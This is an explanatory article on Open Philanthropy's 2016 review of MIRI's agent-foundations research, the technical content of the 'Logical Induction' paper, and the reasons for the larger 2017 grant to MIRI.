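# Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to MIRI and its reassessment after "Logical Induction"

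## Why was Open Philanthropy doubtful of MIRI's research in 2016?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that in the 2010s worked on the mathematics of AI alignment, the problem of building AI systems that reliably pursue beneficial goals. In 2016 the grantmaker Open Philanthropy finished a long review of MIRI's research, was left doubtful, and gave MIRI $500,000. In October 2017 it gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years. One of its main reasons for the larger grant was one outside expert's very positive review of MIRI's work on "logical induction", a way of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. The result already existed during the 2016 review, but hardly anyone involved had seen it.

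Open Philanthropy, then called the Open Philanthropy Project, is now Coefficient Giving. When MIRI (2016) announced the 2016 grant, it described Open Philanthropy as a joint initiative of staff from the foundation Good Ventures and the charity evaluator GiveWell. Potential risks from advanced AI were one of Open Philanthropy's focus areas, and it acknowledged that years of informal conversation with MIRI had contributed to that choice. MIRI began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. For several years its staff mainly wrote about AI safety for the public and co-hosted a conference, the Singularity Summit. In 2013 it changed its name and turned to technical research. By 2016 it was spending about $2 million a year and worked outside mainstream academia.

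Open Philanthropy's doubts concerned MIRI's "agent foundations" research agenda. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) argued that testing and a gut feeling are not enough to justify trust in a system smarter than its designers, who also need a formal account of the problem it is supposed to solve. The paper drew an analogy to chess, for which Claude Shannon described an idealized player in 1950 that works through the tree of possible moves. Nobody can build the full tree, but trees and backtracking became the conceptual tools of computer chess, and MIRI wanted similar tools for reasoning in general. The core of the agenda, "highly reliable agent design", covers how an agent should model a world that contains it, how it should make decisions, how it should reason when it cannot work out every consequence of what it knows,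 and how it can reason about agents more intelligent than itself.

The problem of logical uncertainty is how to reason without knowing every consequence of what one knows. MIRI's *New report* (2015) gives the example of a reasoner who knows a programming language and a program but not what the program outputs. Standard probability theory cannot describe such a reasoner because, as MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* (2016) explains, its axioms require a probability of 0 or 1 for any statement whose truth one could in principle deduce. For example, the definition of π determines whether its 10^100th digit is a 7, so the theory requires certainty one way or the other. Someone who has not computed the digit would more sensibly say about 10%, and MIRI was looking for a theory that allows that answer.

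### How the review worked

Few people had the right background to judge this work, and Open Philanthropy wrote that it had long found MIRI hard to assess. It therefore asked for specific papers. MIRI sent five results from the previous 18 months that it considered particularly noteworthy:

- "Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL", by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, about a theorem prover (software that checks mathematical proofs) that can reason about its own proofs.
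- "Optimal Predictors", an unfinished draft by Vadim Kosoy.
- "Inductive Coherence", by Scott Garrabrant and three colleagues, about probabilities that respect logical relations between claims before anyone has proved them.
- "Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays", by Garrabrant, Nate Soares and Jessica Taylor, about predicting slow computations from the results of faster ones.
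- Logical induction, which MIRI had not yet written up.

The sample leaned towards newer staff at Open Philanthropy's request. It wanted to know what an additional hire would contribute and to avoid older work on which MIRI might have collaborated with Paul Christiano, one of Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers. The others were Dario Amodei, Christopher Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. Two advisers read each of the first four papers. Open Philanthropy also commissioned seven computer science professors and one graduate student as external reviewers.

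Nick Beckstead, the program officer who led the investigation, described the two groups' different jobs in an email that Soares (2016) reprinted in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*. External reviewers were to judge the argument, the novelty and difficulty of the results, and their significance for understanding reasoning under deductive limits. The technical advisers were to judge how far the results advanced MIRI's agenda and how helpful more work of the same kind would be in addressing AI risk. Separately, Daniel Dewey, the program officer for AI risk, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda and talked with MIRI staff many times. Beckstead, Dewey, the executive director Holden Karnofsky and the advisers then met for a day to compare impressions.

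No external reviewer looked at logical induction, because MIRI had asked for confidentiality while Open Philanthropy was commissioning the reviews and there was no paper to send. Instead, MIRI presented the result in person to Dewey and Christiano, who each wrote a review. MIRI considered it more impressive than its older work, but Open Philanthropy said it would remain substantially uncertain about that until it could examine a written version. The written version, *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), appeared later in the same month that MIRI announced the grant.

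### The verdict and the money

Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made "relatively limited progress" on agent foundations, and that the agenda had little potential to reduce risks from advanced AI compared with other research the funder might support. It held the judgment about potential "as particularly tentative" because some advisers thought versions of the research could be quite valuable if done well. The advisers agreed more firmly that the work was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning.

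Both kinds of reviewers found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", with the HOL paper as a notable exception. Open Philanthropy summarized its advisers' view of the whole output as roughly what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisers added that a supervised student would do substantially better. This comparison became the best-known line of the review. It is unclear how much logical induction influenced the comparison, because only two of the people in the room had seen the result.

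A grant to support MIRI's maximal growth would have been about $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more full-time researchers. Open Philanthropy instead gave $500,000 for one year, mainly because it had doubts about the research. It thought any figure between zero and $1.5 million a year was defensible and chose the one that best signalled its attitude.

Open Philanthropy still gave MIRI money, partly because it doubted its own assessment. Christiano had thought about these topics longer than the other advisers and was also the most optimistic about MIRI, which Open Philanthropy took as a sign that people who knew the topics better might think more highly of the work. It also expected the money to bring more researchers, and more varied ones, into a neglected field. MIRI had started a machine learning agenda, which, according to MIRI's *New paper* (2016), would take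 about half of its research time, and Open Philanthropy thought it might come to rate that work more highly. Some of the money was in recognition of MIRI's in-depth writing since 2001 about how to give an AI the right values, when very few others were writing about it. A small part was a "participation grant" for the time senior staff had spent on the review.

Besides its doubts about the papers, Open Philanthropy was concerned that MIRI had little hands-on experience with machine learning. It also believed that MIRI's idiosyncratic and undiplomatic way of communicating had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the alignment problem.

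### What the reviewers wrote

Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) contains nine reviews, three for each finished paper. They vary more than the summary verdict suggests.

The external reviewer of the HOL paper was impressed. Gödel's theorems prevent a sufficiently strong and consistent logical system from proving its own consistency, which seems to rule out software that checks proofs about its own successors. Fallenstein and Kumar built a tower of systems in which each level can be used to justify trust in the one below. This required a somewhat stronger assumption about the existence of very large sets. The reviewer knew of no earlier system that could do this to arbitrary depth in a general-purpose theorem prover, and guessed that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately.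 One reservation was that Fallenstein and Kumar had not tried the method on an actual self-updating program. Both technical advisers who read the paper respected it but doubted that it mattered for safety, because they expected real AI systems to reason by heuristics rather than by proving theorems.

"Inductive Coherence" got worse reviews. One external reviewer saw no reason why its conditions were the right ones for a reasoner to satisfy. This reviewer also noted that the algorithm's running time is doubly exponential, and suspected that a user who stopped it early might have no way to tell how close its current answer was to the final one. The other external reviewer was "not extremely impressed" and wanted natural examples in which the method gave sensible probabilities and older ones did not. The internal reviewer questioned the paper's relevance, because its guarantees concern what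 a system will do eventually, while safety depends on what a fixed system does after a finite amount of thinking. This reviewer was more interested in MIRI's trouble reconciling the paper's notion of good reasoning with a second one, from "Asymptotic Convergence". "I'm still not super optimistic," the reviewer wrote, while allowing that this line of work might turn into something more exciting.

"Asymptotic Convergence" received the harshest comments. One external reviewer thought any competent graduate student with mathematical maturity could derive the main results in "a day or two", and did not expect the methods to lead to significant future work. The other estimated that an expert would need a couple of weeks, plus a month or two to write a correct argument, and found several gaps in the proofs that could probably be fixed with considerable effort. This reviewer also considered the project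 close to self-defeating because it assumed unlimited computing power to study a problem that arises from limited computing power. The internal reviewer considered logical uncertainty a worthwhile topic but thought the paper did little to address it.

The forecast of no significant future work looks poor in hindsight, at least by MIRI's account, since MIRI wrote that the two Garrabrant papers "led directly" to logical induction. But the reviewer was judging one paper without knowing of the unpublished result, and may well have been right about how hard that paper was. Soares, then MIRI's executive director and a co-author of the paper, called this review "quite good" and agreed with nearly all of it. He thought neither paper was compelling alone. MIRI cared that the obvious method for respecting logical relations did not fit with the obvious method for learning statistical patterns.

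### Soares's predictions

Before the reviews came in, Beckstead had asked MIRI to predict their results. Soares answered with rough probabilities and warned that he had not thought hard about them. His probabilities for the external reviewers were as follows.

| Paper | "Bad" | "Meh" | "Good" | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Inductive Coherence" | 20% | 60% | 20% | Two unenthusiastic reviews |
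| "Asymptotic Convergence" | 35% | 57% | 8% | Two negative reviews |
| "Optimal Predictors" | 40% | 35% | 25% | Very mixed, counting the advisers' reviews |
| HOL paper | 25% | 65% | 10% | One very positive review |

He predicted the reviews of the two Garrabrant papers well, including some details beyond the overall verdicts. He expected reviewers to complain that "Asymptotic Convergence" ignored standard simplifications from online learning, the field of machine learning it borrowed from, and they did. He was wrong to expect that most readers would fail to understand the HOL paper, although a single reviewer is weak evidence. He was also wrong about errors, having written that he would be quite surprised by serious technical flaws. He later conceded that the proof in "Asymptotic Convergence" was "a bit lax", and Taylor posted clarifications of two disputed steps. His published reply does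 not address a further objection, that the proof treats a random quantity as if it were fixed.

Open Philanthropy reported that MIRI had also predicted, more broadly, that without much more back-and-forth, reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not MIRI had made substantial progress. If that is true, the negative reviews are weak evidence about MIRI's progress, because they would have been much the same either way. Open Philanthropy saw no compelling alternative way to measure progress beyond the long conversations it was already having. But MIRI's argument would excuse poor work just as well as good work. The HOL review is also some evidence against the argument, because a reviewer with the right background recognized an achievement from the paper alone.

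Eliezer Yudkowsky, a senior researcher at MIRI, objected to this way of judging research in comments written before the reviews, which Soares also reprinted. Yudkowsky thought progress in AI safety mostly looked like conceptual clarity. In his example, people first joke that holding the off switch of a powerful AI might be dangerous, and later someone precisely states the open problem of making an AI indifferent to whether anyone presses it. He took difficult proofs as a sign that researchers were still "flailing around". He expected the ideas that eventually work to have simple cores and to seem obvious to a reviewer who had not spent years on the problem. On this view, asking how long a graduate student would need measures the wrong thing. He may be right, but many results are easy because they contain little, and his comments give an outsider no quick way to distinguish those results from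 valuable ones.

Soares's own replies were more conciliatory. He accepted that the algorithms were impractical but said that practicality had never been the goal. The existing ideals of inductive reasoning cannot be computed, so he counted even a doubly exponential algorithm as progress. He thought the real disagreement was over two broader questions, which reviews of individual papers could not settle. He was more pessimistic than the advisers about aligning very capable systems without a principled understanding of how they reason, and more hopeful that basic research could change which kind of AI gets built first.

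### Did MIRI send the wrong papers?

In October 2016, during MIRI's annual fundraiser, Gregory Lewis, a critic from within the effective altruism community (people who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and time), discussed the review in a public exchange with MIRI staff. Lewis worried more about the quality of the research than its relevance. MIRI was known to have published little, so Lewis thought a funder would obviously check technical quality, and sending weak papers because they led up to a better one seemed a surprising mistake. Lewis did not accept that the reviewers had simply lacked background, since Dewey and Christiano had both worked with MIRI before, and found it hard to imagine a fairer hearing. Lewis thought it more likely that MIRI was not doing that much good research.

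Soares called the choice of papers an honest miscommunication. Beckstead had asked for MIRI's most important results, which included the incompatibility between the frameworks of the two Garrabrant papers. Soares had counted the two papers as a single result, but they were reviewed as two. He admitted that they were technically easy, and said the proof in "Asymptotic Convergence" had taken less than a week. MIRI also had few papers to choose from, having released only ten directly related to its technical agendas between January 2015 and March 2016. To impress outsiders, he might have picked Andrew Critch's paper on cooperation between programs and a paper on the "grain of truth" problem in game theory, which he had given a better than 40% chance of a "good" external verdict. MIRI did submit the grain of truth paper, but Open Philanthropy left it out because it did not meet other criteria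 for the sample.

That last fact weakens Lewis's charge, since MIRI did offer at least one paper that it expected academics to like. It does less to explain Dewey's doubts, which rested on far more than the papers. Soares mostly blamed himself for those doubts. Midway through the process, Dewey had written up his understanding of MIRI's views, and the document showed Soares that he had been unclear on many points he thought he had explained well. Soares hoped that better explanations would change Open Philanthropy's mind, but Lewis doubted that more writing from MIRI would change anyone's. Lewis thought MIRI needed tangible accomplishments, such as good papers and the esteem of other researchers, and he allowed that the problem would probably fix itself if logical induction took off as MIRI hoped.

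## What does "Logical Induction" prove, and where did it come from?

The main theorem of "Logical Induction" is that a computer program can assign probabilities to every statement of a formal language so that no efficient betting strategy makes unlimited profits from them at limited risk. Garrabrant and colleagues use this one property to derive many others that earlier writers had wanted from a reasoner uncertain about mathematics.

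Ordinary probability theory leaves no room for such uncertainty because of the rule that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, and call this claim φ. Then φ follows from the axioms of arithmetic, so "1+1=2" implies it, and anyone who obeys the rule must be at least as sure of φ as of 1+1=2. The statistician I. J. Good had recognized the problem by 1950. Some later proposals applied the rule only after the reasoner had proved that A implies B, which permits doubt about φ but does not determine how much is reasonable.

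### Two subproblems

In April 2016 MIRI announced that it had split this question into two parts and could solve each separately. One part concerns logical relations between claims: "this program outputs an odd number" and "this program outputs an even number" should get probabilities that sum to at most 1, even before anyone can run the program. The other part concerns frequencies, as in the example of assigning a 10% probability to a distant digit of π being 7.

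"Inductive Coherence" dealt with logical relations. Suppose a program can quickly write down an endless series of triplets of claims, and in each triplet exactly one claim is provably true. The paper's definition requires the sum of the three probabilities to approach 1 as the series goes on, even if the reasoner has not yet found the proofs. "Asymptotic Convergence" dealt with frequencies. Its forecaster may have to make many more predictions before it learns how an earlier one turned out. The algorithm handles this delay by scoring candidate forecasting methods on predictions spaced widely enough that each result is known before the next scored prediction.

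MIRI reported that the methods for one part did not appear to help with the other. "Inductive Coherence" belongs to a tradition of combining logic with probability, while "Asymptotic Convergence" treats the task as online learning, in which a program improves its predictions as results arrive. MIRI said the two approaches looked quite difficult to reconcile, though it had no proof that they were incompatible.

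### A market in mathematical claims

Logical induction replaces both approaches with a market that runs over days numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Each day, a "deductive process" outputs a finite list of proved statements, and it never withdraws any. In Garrabrant and colleagues' standard example, the list for day n contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the whole numbers) with a proof of at most n characters.

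Each day the reasoner gives every sentence a probability, which it must treat as the price of a share in that sentence. A share is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a probability of 70% means anyone may buy or sell shares at 70 cents.

The traders are computer programs whose running time on day n is bounded by a polynomial in n. Each day, a trader places orders that depend on the prices up to and including that day's. The orders must vary continuously with the prices, so an order may change quickly as a price moves but may never jump. For instance, a trader may not buy a full share at every price below 50 cents and sell one at every price from 50 cents up.

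Most shares have no settled value for a long time, so the definition of profit considers every possibility that is still open. A "world" is an assignment of true or false to all sentences, and it remains open on day n if simple Boolean logic does not rule it out given the list Dₙ. If a trader makes the trades T₁, T₂, and so on, its possible net worth takes the values

W(T₁ + … + Tₙ), for every day n and every world W still open on day n.

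The trader *exploits* the market if this set of values has a lower bound but no upper bound. Prices satisfy the *logical induction criterion* if no polynomial-time trader exploits them, and any such sequence of prices is a logical inductor.

Suppose shares in "1+1=2" always cost 50 cents, and a trader buys one every day. Until the proof appears, the trader might lose everything it has spent. Afterwards every share is worth $1, so the trader gains 50 cents a day without further risk. These prices fail the criterion because the trader's gains grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded.

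The idea adapts an old argument for ordinary probability theory. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti held that a rational person's probabilities should never let a bookmaker construct a set of bets that the person is certain to lose. That standard is too strict for a reasoner with limited time, because a bookmaker can win by knowing one theorem that the reasoner does not. Garrabrant and colleagues weaken the standard by limiting the bookmaker to polynomial time and allowing the reasoner any finite loss.

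### How one criterion covers both subproblems

Suppose a program prints a single number for each input, and on day n the market prices the claims "it prints 3 on input n" and "it prints 4 on input n" at 70 and 60 cents. A trader who sells one share of each collects $1.30. At most one claim can be true, so the trader will owe at most $1 and gain at least 30 cents, without needing to know what the program prints.

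Until the deductive process rules out the world in which both claims are true, though, the trader might on paper owe $2 and be 70 cents down. If it sold a new pair every day, these losses could pile up. It therefore sells one pair and waits until the deductive process rules out that world before selling the next mispriced pair, so it can never be more than 70 cents down. If the market makes this kind of mistake on infinitely many days, the trader's gains have no upper limit. The day-n prices of a logical inductor must therefore eventually stop adding up to noticeably more than $1. The same reasoning covers more complicated relations, such as seven claims of which exactly three are true.

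A different trade exploits prices that don't match frequencies. Garrabrant and colleagues use the digit of π whose position is given by the Ackermann function of n. The function grows so fast that a polynomial-time trader can't compute that digit on day n, though it could compute the nth digit. Suppose that a tenth of these digits are sevens, and that no efficient rule can pick out a subset with a different proportion. If the market always prices "this digit is a 7" at 50 cents, a trader who sells it collects 50 cents a share and pays out $1 one time in ten, for an average gain of 40 cents a share.

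The delay before claims settle is again a problem. A seller who sold a share every day would accumulate unsettled claims, and in one of the open worlds all of them are sevens, so the seller loses 50 cents on each. Because those possible losses grow without limit, the seller would not count as exploiting the market. The trader in the proof therefore never has more than one share's worth of unsettled claims, and it sells again only as earlier claims settle. It can then lose at most 50 cents on its open position. The settled trades may start with an unlucky run, but the average gain of 40 cents eventually outweighs any such run, so the trader's total loss is bounded. A buyer could exploit a market that always charged 5 cents in the same way. Under the assumption about π, which the theorem does not prove, the price has to approach 10 cents.

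### The algorithm

Garrabrant and colleagues then merge all the traders into one to show that unexploitable prices exist and that a program can find them.

Their program lists every polynomial-time trader by pairing every possible program with every polynomial time limit and cutting the program off when its time is up. It runs each trader with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on, and scales down any order that could take the trader past its budget in a world that is still open. Then it adds the budgeted traders together, with one more trader joining each day. Trader number k with a budget of b dollars gets a weight of 2^(−k−b), and these weights limit the combined trader's possible losses to $2. If any single trader could exploit the market, the combined trader could too, because it receives a fixed fraction of that trader's profits.

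The program must now find prices at which the combined trader cannot profit much. A rule could adjust prices by raising each one by the number of shares the trader would buy at the current prices, lowering it by the number the trader would sell, and keeping the result between $0 and $1. Orders vary continuously with prices, so Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that the rule leaves at least one set of prices unchanged. At those prices the trader buys only shares that cost $1 and sells only shares that cost $0, so it cannot gain in any world. The program searches by brute force for prices close enough to these that the trader can gain at most 2^(−n) dollars on day n, and so at most $1 over all days. The combined trader therefore fails to exploit the market, and so does every trader it combines.

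Continuity also resolves a paradox. The sentence "this sentence's price today is below 50 cents" is true if the price is below 50 cents, which makes a share worth $1, and false otherwise, which makes a share worthless. If traders could switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents, no price would be stable. With continuous traders, a stable price exists, and over a series of such sentences it gets so close to 50 cents that no efficient trader can predict which side it will fall on.

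### What follows from the criterion

The price of every sentence eventually settles, because otherwise a trader could buy low and sell high forever. The final prices are coherent, with theorems at 1, contradictions at 0, and sentences that the axioms leave undecided strictly in between. An algorithm that Abram Demski published in 2012 already gave coherent probabilities in the limit.

The advance is that the market can price theorems near $1 before they are proved. If a polynomial-time program can write down a series of theorems, the price of the nth theorem on day n approaches $1, even if the proofs take 1 day, then 10, then 100, so the market's lead over the proofs keeps growing. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to how the mathematician G. H. Hardy might check enough of Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas to start believing the next one before he could verify it.

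Logical inductors are also calibrated in a qualified sense. Among claims given a probability near 80%, the proportion that are true tends to 80% if it converges at all, which it may not. In one of the paper's examples, a single unpredictable digit decides one claim, another decides the next 10, another the next 100, and so on. A probability of 50% is right for each claim, yet the track record would look badly calibrated on most days.

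The self-trust theorem shows that a logical inductor trusts its own later probabilities. Given that it will later assign a statement φ a probability above 95%, it now assigns φ at least about 95%, even if it would otherwise consider φ unlikely. The theorem mattered to MIRI's agenda because formal proof systems cannot have strong versions of this trust. But it covers only the inductor's own later probabilities, and MIRI also wanted to understand how an agent could trust a differently designed successor.

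The paper lists 17 properties that earlier authors had proposed for good reasoning about logic. Its algorithm is designed to have two of them, computability and resistance to exploitation, and ten more follow as theorems. Garrabrant and colleagues take this as evidence that the criterion captures part of what good reasoning is. The argument is somewhat persuasive, because a criterion chosen for only two properties might easily have failed the others. But Garrabrant and colleagues concede that there is room to disagree about properties that hold only in the very long run.

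### The limits

"Logical Induction" calls its algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". The algorithm wastes computing power, and it is not a decision procedure, since it cannot determine which questions are worth thinking about, let alone what an agent should do.

Nearly all the guarantees concern the long run, and no algorithm can fully fix this. Suppose a computable formula gave, for every provable sentence and every threshold below $1, a deadline after which the sentence's price stays above that threshold. One could then test any sentence by searching for a proof while watching its price. Either the search would find a proof, or the price would settle below $1 and eventually be below some threshold after its deadline. This procedure would decide which sentences are provable, which is known to be impossible for theories that can describe computations.

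A logical inductor can also have bad prices on any finite number of days. If someone replaced all its prices on day 23 with zeros, it would still be a logical inductor. Logical induction gives much stronger guarantees than "Inductive Coherence", but the internal reviewer's objection to that paper's long-run guarantees also applies to these stronger ones.

Garrabrant and colleagues compare their result to Ray Solomonoff's 1960s theory of prediction, which no computer can carry out. Practical machine learning now commonly uses the theory's basic scheme of consulting many predictors, rewarding accuracy and penalizing complexity. Garrabrant and colleagues hoped that logical induction would lead to similar methods for reasoning about logic.

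### How Garrabrant found it

Scott Garrabrant began working on the problem in 2013, before joining MIRI. That December he described a proposal to Demski, whom he knew from a local meetup. Demski turned out to have a better one. They later gave up on Garrabrant's proposal because, under it, learning that A implies B could sharply reduce the probability of B.

In August 2014 the two visited MIRI and discussed giving a late digit of π a probability of one tenth. Garrabrant soon developed this into a problem he called the Benford test. Under Benford's law, about 30% of the numbers in many collections begin with a 1. An algorithm passes the test if it gives about that probability to the claim that some number far too large to compute begins with a 1. In March 2015, after months of failures, he found an algorithm that passed, though he considered it ugly. In *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* (2015),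 Garrabrant wrote up a failed attempt based on Solomonoff's theory because "the fact that it does not work is surprising and insightful".

The algorithm that passed did not obviously settle on a probability for any single sentence, whereas Demski's did. Garrabrant set out to combine the two behaviours, and in July 2015 he defined inductive coherence as a step towards this. In February 2016 he noticed that an algorithm with either defect would lose to some gambler who starts with limited wealth, sees the prices and chooses when to bet. Probabilities that no such gambler could beat would have neither defect. Jessica Taylor pointed out that continuity could make such probabilities possible, and the two of them showed the same day that it worked. MIRI spent the next six months cleaning up the theory.

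MIRI therefore had the core of the result about two months before its April announcement, which presented the combination as an open problem. For much of that period, it had not decided whether to make logical induction public. This sequence supports Soares's view that the tension between the two precursor papers mattered more than either paper alone. The papers' main contribution was a pair of tests for a better theory, and a reviewer who saw one paper at a time could hardly have judged that contribution.

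### Early reception

One early response from outside MIRI was *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (Yuan, 2016), posted on a group blog for mathematicians a week after the paper appeared. Yuan explained the result, called it exciting and hoped that mathematicians would pay more attention to it. Yuan also speculated that it might clarify the informal probabilistic arguments mathematicians use for and against hard conjectures.

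The philosopher David Corfield, who had written about degrees of belief in mathematics, was less satisfied. He argued in the comments that one of the most interesting questions is what gives a mathematician a reasoned degree of belief in a particular conjecture. Often it is an analogy with something already proved, and he expected the algorithm to contribute very little there. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, one of the paper's authors, replied that a logical inductor does learn analogies of a kind. If a program can efficiently list two series of claims whose truth values usually match, the inductor's prices come to reflect the match. The mathematician Mike Shulman found this philosophically interesting but doubted that many real analogies take that form.

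Benson-Tilsen agreed, but added a more general argument. If human mathematicians make creative leaps by a procedure that a polynomial-time program could carry out, then that program is among the traders, and the inductor's probabilities must become at least as accurate as the mathematicians'. This is true in the long run, but it does not help anyone who wants to know how likely a given conjecture is today, which was closer to Corfield's question.

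MIRI was "cautiously optimistic" that the result would help with AI alignment. One of its examples was an AI system that learns what a person wants by watching them play chess. If the person blunders, the system should not conclude that they wanted to lose. That mistake is hard to avoid with standard models, which assume that people see all the consequences of what they know. A logical inductor could model someone who does not. MIRI suggested this as future research, and "Logical Induction" contains no such application.

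*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a shorter version of "Logical Induction" without proofs, acknowledges that the way the algorithm updates its probabilities is "not very transparent". The theorems establish that the prices become reasonable, but they do not clearly explain why a particular piece of reasoning should move a particular price. That was a significant gap for a research agenda meant to make the reasoning of AI systems understandable.

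## Why did Open Philanthropy raise its support to $3.75 million in 2017?

When Open Philanthropy made the 2016 grant, it wrote that there was a strong chance of renewal after a year. It thought its main questions about MIRI would take more than a year to answer, and that recurring support would help MIRI plan. It expected to reassess MIRI in more depth in 2018. To win another renewal then, MIRI would probably need a "stronger and easier-to-evaluate case" for the relevance of agent foundations, impressive results from its machine learning agenda, or some other new benefit.

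A renewal in 2017 was therefore unsurprising. But the yearly amount rose to two and a half times its previous level, and the new commitment ran for three years, well past the date of the planned reassessment.

### Dewey's doubts in July 2017

Three months before the grant, little public evidence suggested that Open Philanthropy was becoming more favorable toward MIRI's research. Daniel Dewey, who had studied the agenda at length for the 2016 review, posted his views on the Effective Altruism Forum in *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work* (2017). GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading LessWrong, lists a link to the essay dated July 9. Dewey led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety but was giving his own opinion. He noted that colleagues, technical advisers and MIRI staff had disputed parts of the draft.

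Dewey agreed with MIRI that existing theories of ideal reasoning were unsatisfying and that some design mistakes in an advanced AI could be catastrophic, but he doubted that MIRI's kind of theory would prevent those mistakes. He gave about a 20% chance that highly reliable agent design would significantly help people build aligned systems around the time that advanced AI became possible, assuming it reached maturity and researchers did relatively little other alignment work.

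Dewey's figure was low partly because he knew of no case in which a complete set of axioms for some aspect of reasoning had helped anyone design an AI system or fix its problems. The closest examples were Solomonoff's theory of prediction and AIXI, an idealized agent based on it, and neither seemed to apply to real systems. Two accomplished machine learning researchers had told him that AIXI was a useful source of inspiration. He thought work on logical uncertainty might become one too, but considered this a much weaker argument for the work than MIRI's.

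His other reason was that the agenda had few strong advocates among AI researchers. If it were very promising, he would have expected more, especially among people who took AI risk seriously. He gave the most weight to the views of the technical advisers, whom he considered some of the best-qualified outsiders. He thought MIRI's distance from academia and unusual writing style explained part of the indifference, but probably not most of it. The 2016 reviewers had generally described the papers accurately and praised the HOL paper, which would have been less likely if style alone had put them off. Researchers had also taken up other topics that MIRI proposed, such as corrigibility, the problem of building AI systems that accept correction.

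Dewey also gave the best argument he knew against this reasoning. He was fairly sure that MIRI's work on decision theory was a significant advance in philosophy, mostly because of conversations with a very small number of philosophers who had seriously evaluated it. Yet few professional philosophers had become advocates of it either, which he blamed on social dynamics and poor communication. He did not explain AI researchers' view of agent design the same way, because he had no similar assurance that the work was good.

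He then halved his estimate to about 10% to account for other research. The alternative he found most promising was to train AI systems directly to reason in ways that match human examples or that people approve of, an idea he took largely from Christiano. If it worked, MIRI's theory would add little.

A 10% chance was enough to make Dewey "excited to support at least some" of the work, since other funders were likely to neglect it and MIRI could readily use more money. But he expected most of the value of Open Philanthropy's grants in technical AI safety to come from drawing capable people into the field, and agent design seemed less likely to attract them than other research. He thought MIRI was already about the right size, and he was ambivalent about paying for it to grow.

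### Replies from Soares and others

Soares called Dewey's account of MIRI's reasons a decent summary but corrected one point. Dewey had said MIRI believed that even minor mistakes in an advanced AI were likely to be catastrophic. Soares was thinking of early design choices that seem small but later make a system extremely difficult to align. He compared them to the early 1970s decision about how the C programming language should mark the end of a piece of text, which is still a major source of security flaws. He did not think an AI system had to be free of bugs or proven safe before anyone ran it.

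Soares argued that any system reasoning realistically about the physical world will be uncertain about logical facts as well as empirical ones, and that its designers should understand how it handles both. MIRI had no particular accident in mind when it chose to study logical uncertainty. Soares expected a good theory of it to be useful in the way that Bayesian probability and Judea Pearl's theory of causation had been. He considered these better precedents than AIXI, which he thought had had limited influence partly because it combined ideas the field was already using.

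Other commenters took up the argument about missing advocates, which Soares had not addressed. One, who had spent four years in machine learning, thought the field's reaction was not very informative because MIRI's work was "just not on people's radar". Another pointed out that all four technical advisers either had a background in machine learning or favoured an approach to alignment based on it, so they might share a blind spot. Someone replied that Christiano had started out pursuing MIRI's approach and that they could think of nobody outside MIRI who knew it better. The second commenter answered by listing people outside MIRI's staff who had been writing about agent foundations.

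A commenter also questioned the second step of Dewey's estimate, worried that Christiano's approach looked better only because fewer people had tried to find its flaws. Christiano agreed that it had received less discussion, but said it was concrete enough to be easier to criticize. He also thought many of its problems would eventually come up for MIRI. Logical inductors, for instance, have reliability problems similar to those of machine learning systems, so MIRI would have to solve those problems or define induction differently.

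Dewey did not discuss "Logical Induction", which had been public for ten months. For outside researchers' opinions, he relied mainly on the 2016 review, in which no external reviewer had seen the result. Nobody in the exchange pointed out this gap in his evidence.

### The October writeup

Open Philanthropy's writeup of the new grant, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (October 16, 2017), gives two main reasons for raising MIRI's funding "sooner than expected".

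The first reason was that a machine learning researcher gave the work on logical induction a "very positive review". According to Open Philanthropy, the reviewer was interested in AI safety and was rated as outstanding by at least one of its close advisers and by the machine learning community in general. Open Philanthropy had previously found nobody who met these criteria to a comparable extent and was comparably excited about MIRI's technical research.

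Open Philanthropy added that it would not generally make a comparable grant to a lab on the strength of such a review alone. The review significantly strengthened the case it had already made for MIRI in 2016, which included MIRI's thoughtfulness about AI risk, its shared values and its distinctive perspective.

The balance of its advisers' opinions and arguments still left Open Philanthropy "skeptical of the value of MIRI's research". But it now saw a "much more robust" case that the research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable", given how different it was from other work on AI safety.

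These positions are compatible because a funder can expect a line of research to fail and still pay for it if success would be valuable enough and few others are trying. Dewey's 10% estimate was arguably already a nontrivial chance. Open Philanthropy published no new estimate. A more robust case does not require a higher probability, so the organization may only have become more confident that the chance was not close to zero.

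The review is also a partial answer to Dewey's argument about missing advocates, though this is an inference, since Open Philanthropy did not make the connection in its writeup. In July, Dewey had written that he did not know how many strong advocates it would take to change his mind, and that much would depend on who they were and why they were interested. The reviewer, an outstanding machine learning researcher who cared about safety, was the kind of person whose absence he had counted against the agenda. Like the few philosophers who had reassured Dewey about MIRI's decision theory, the reviewer was qualified, had studied the work closely and thought highly of it. This makes it easier to believe that other researchers were indifferent because they had not looked at the work.

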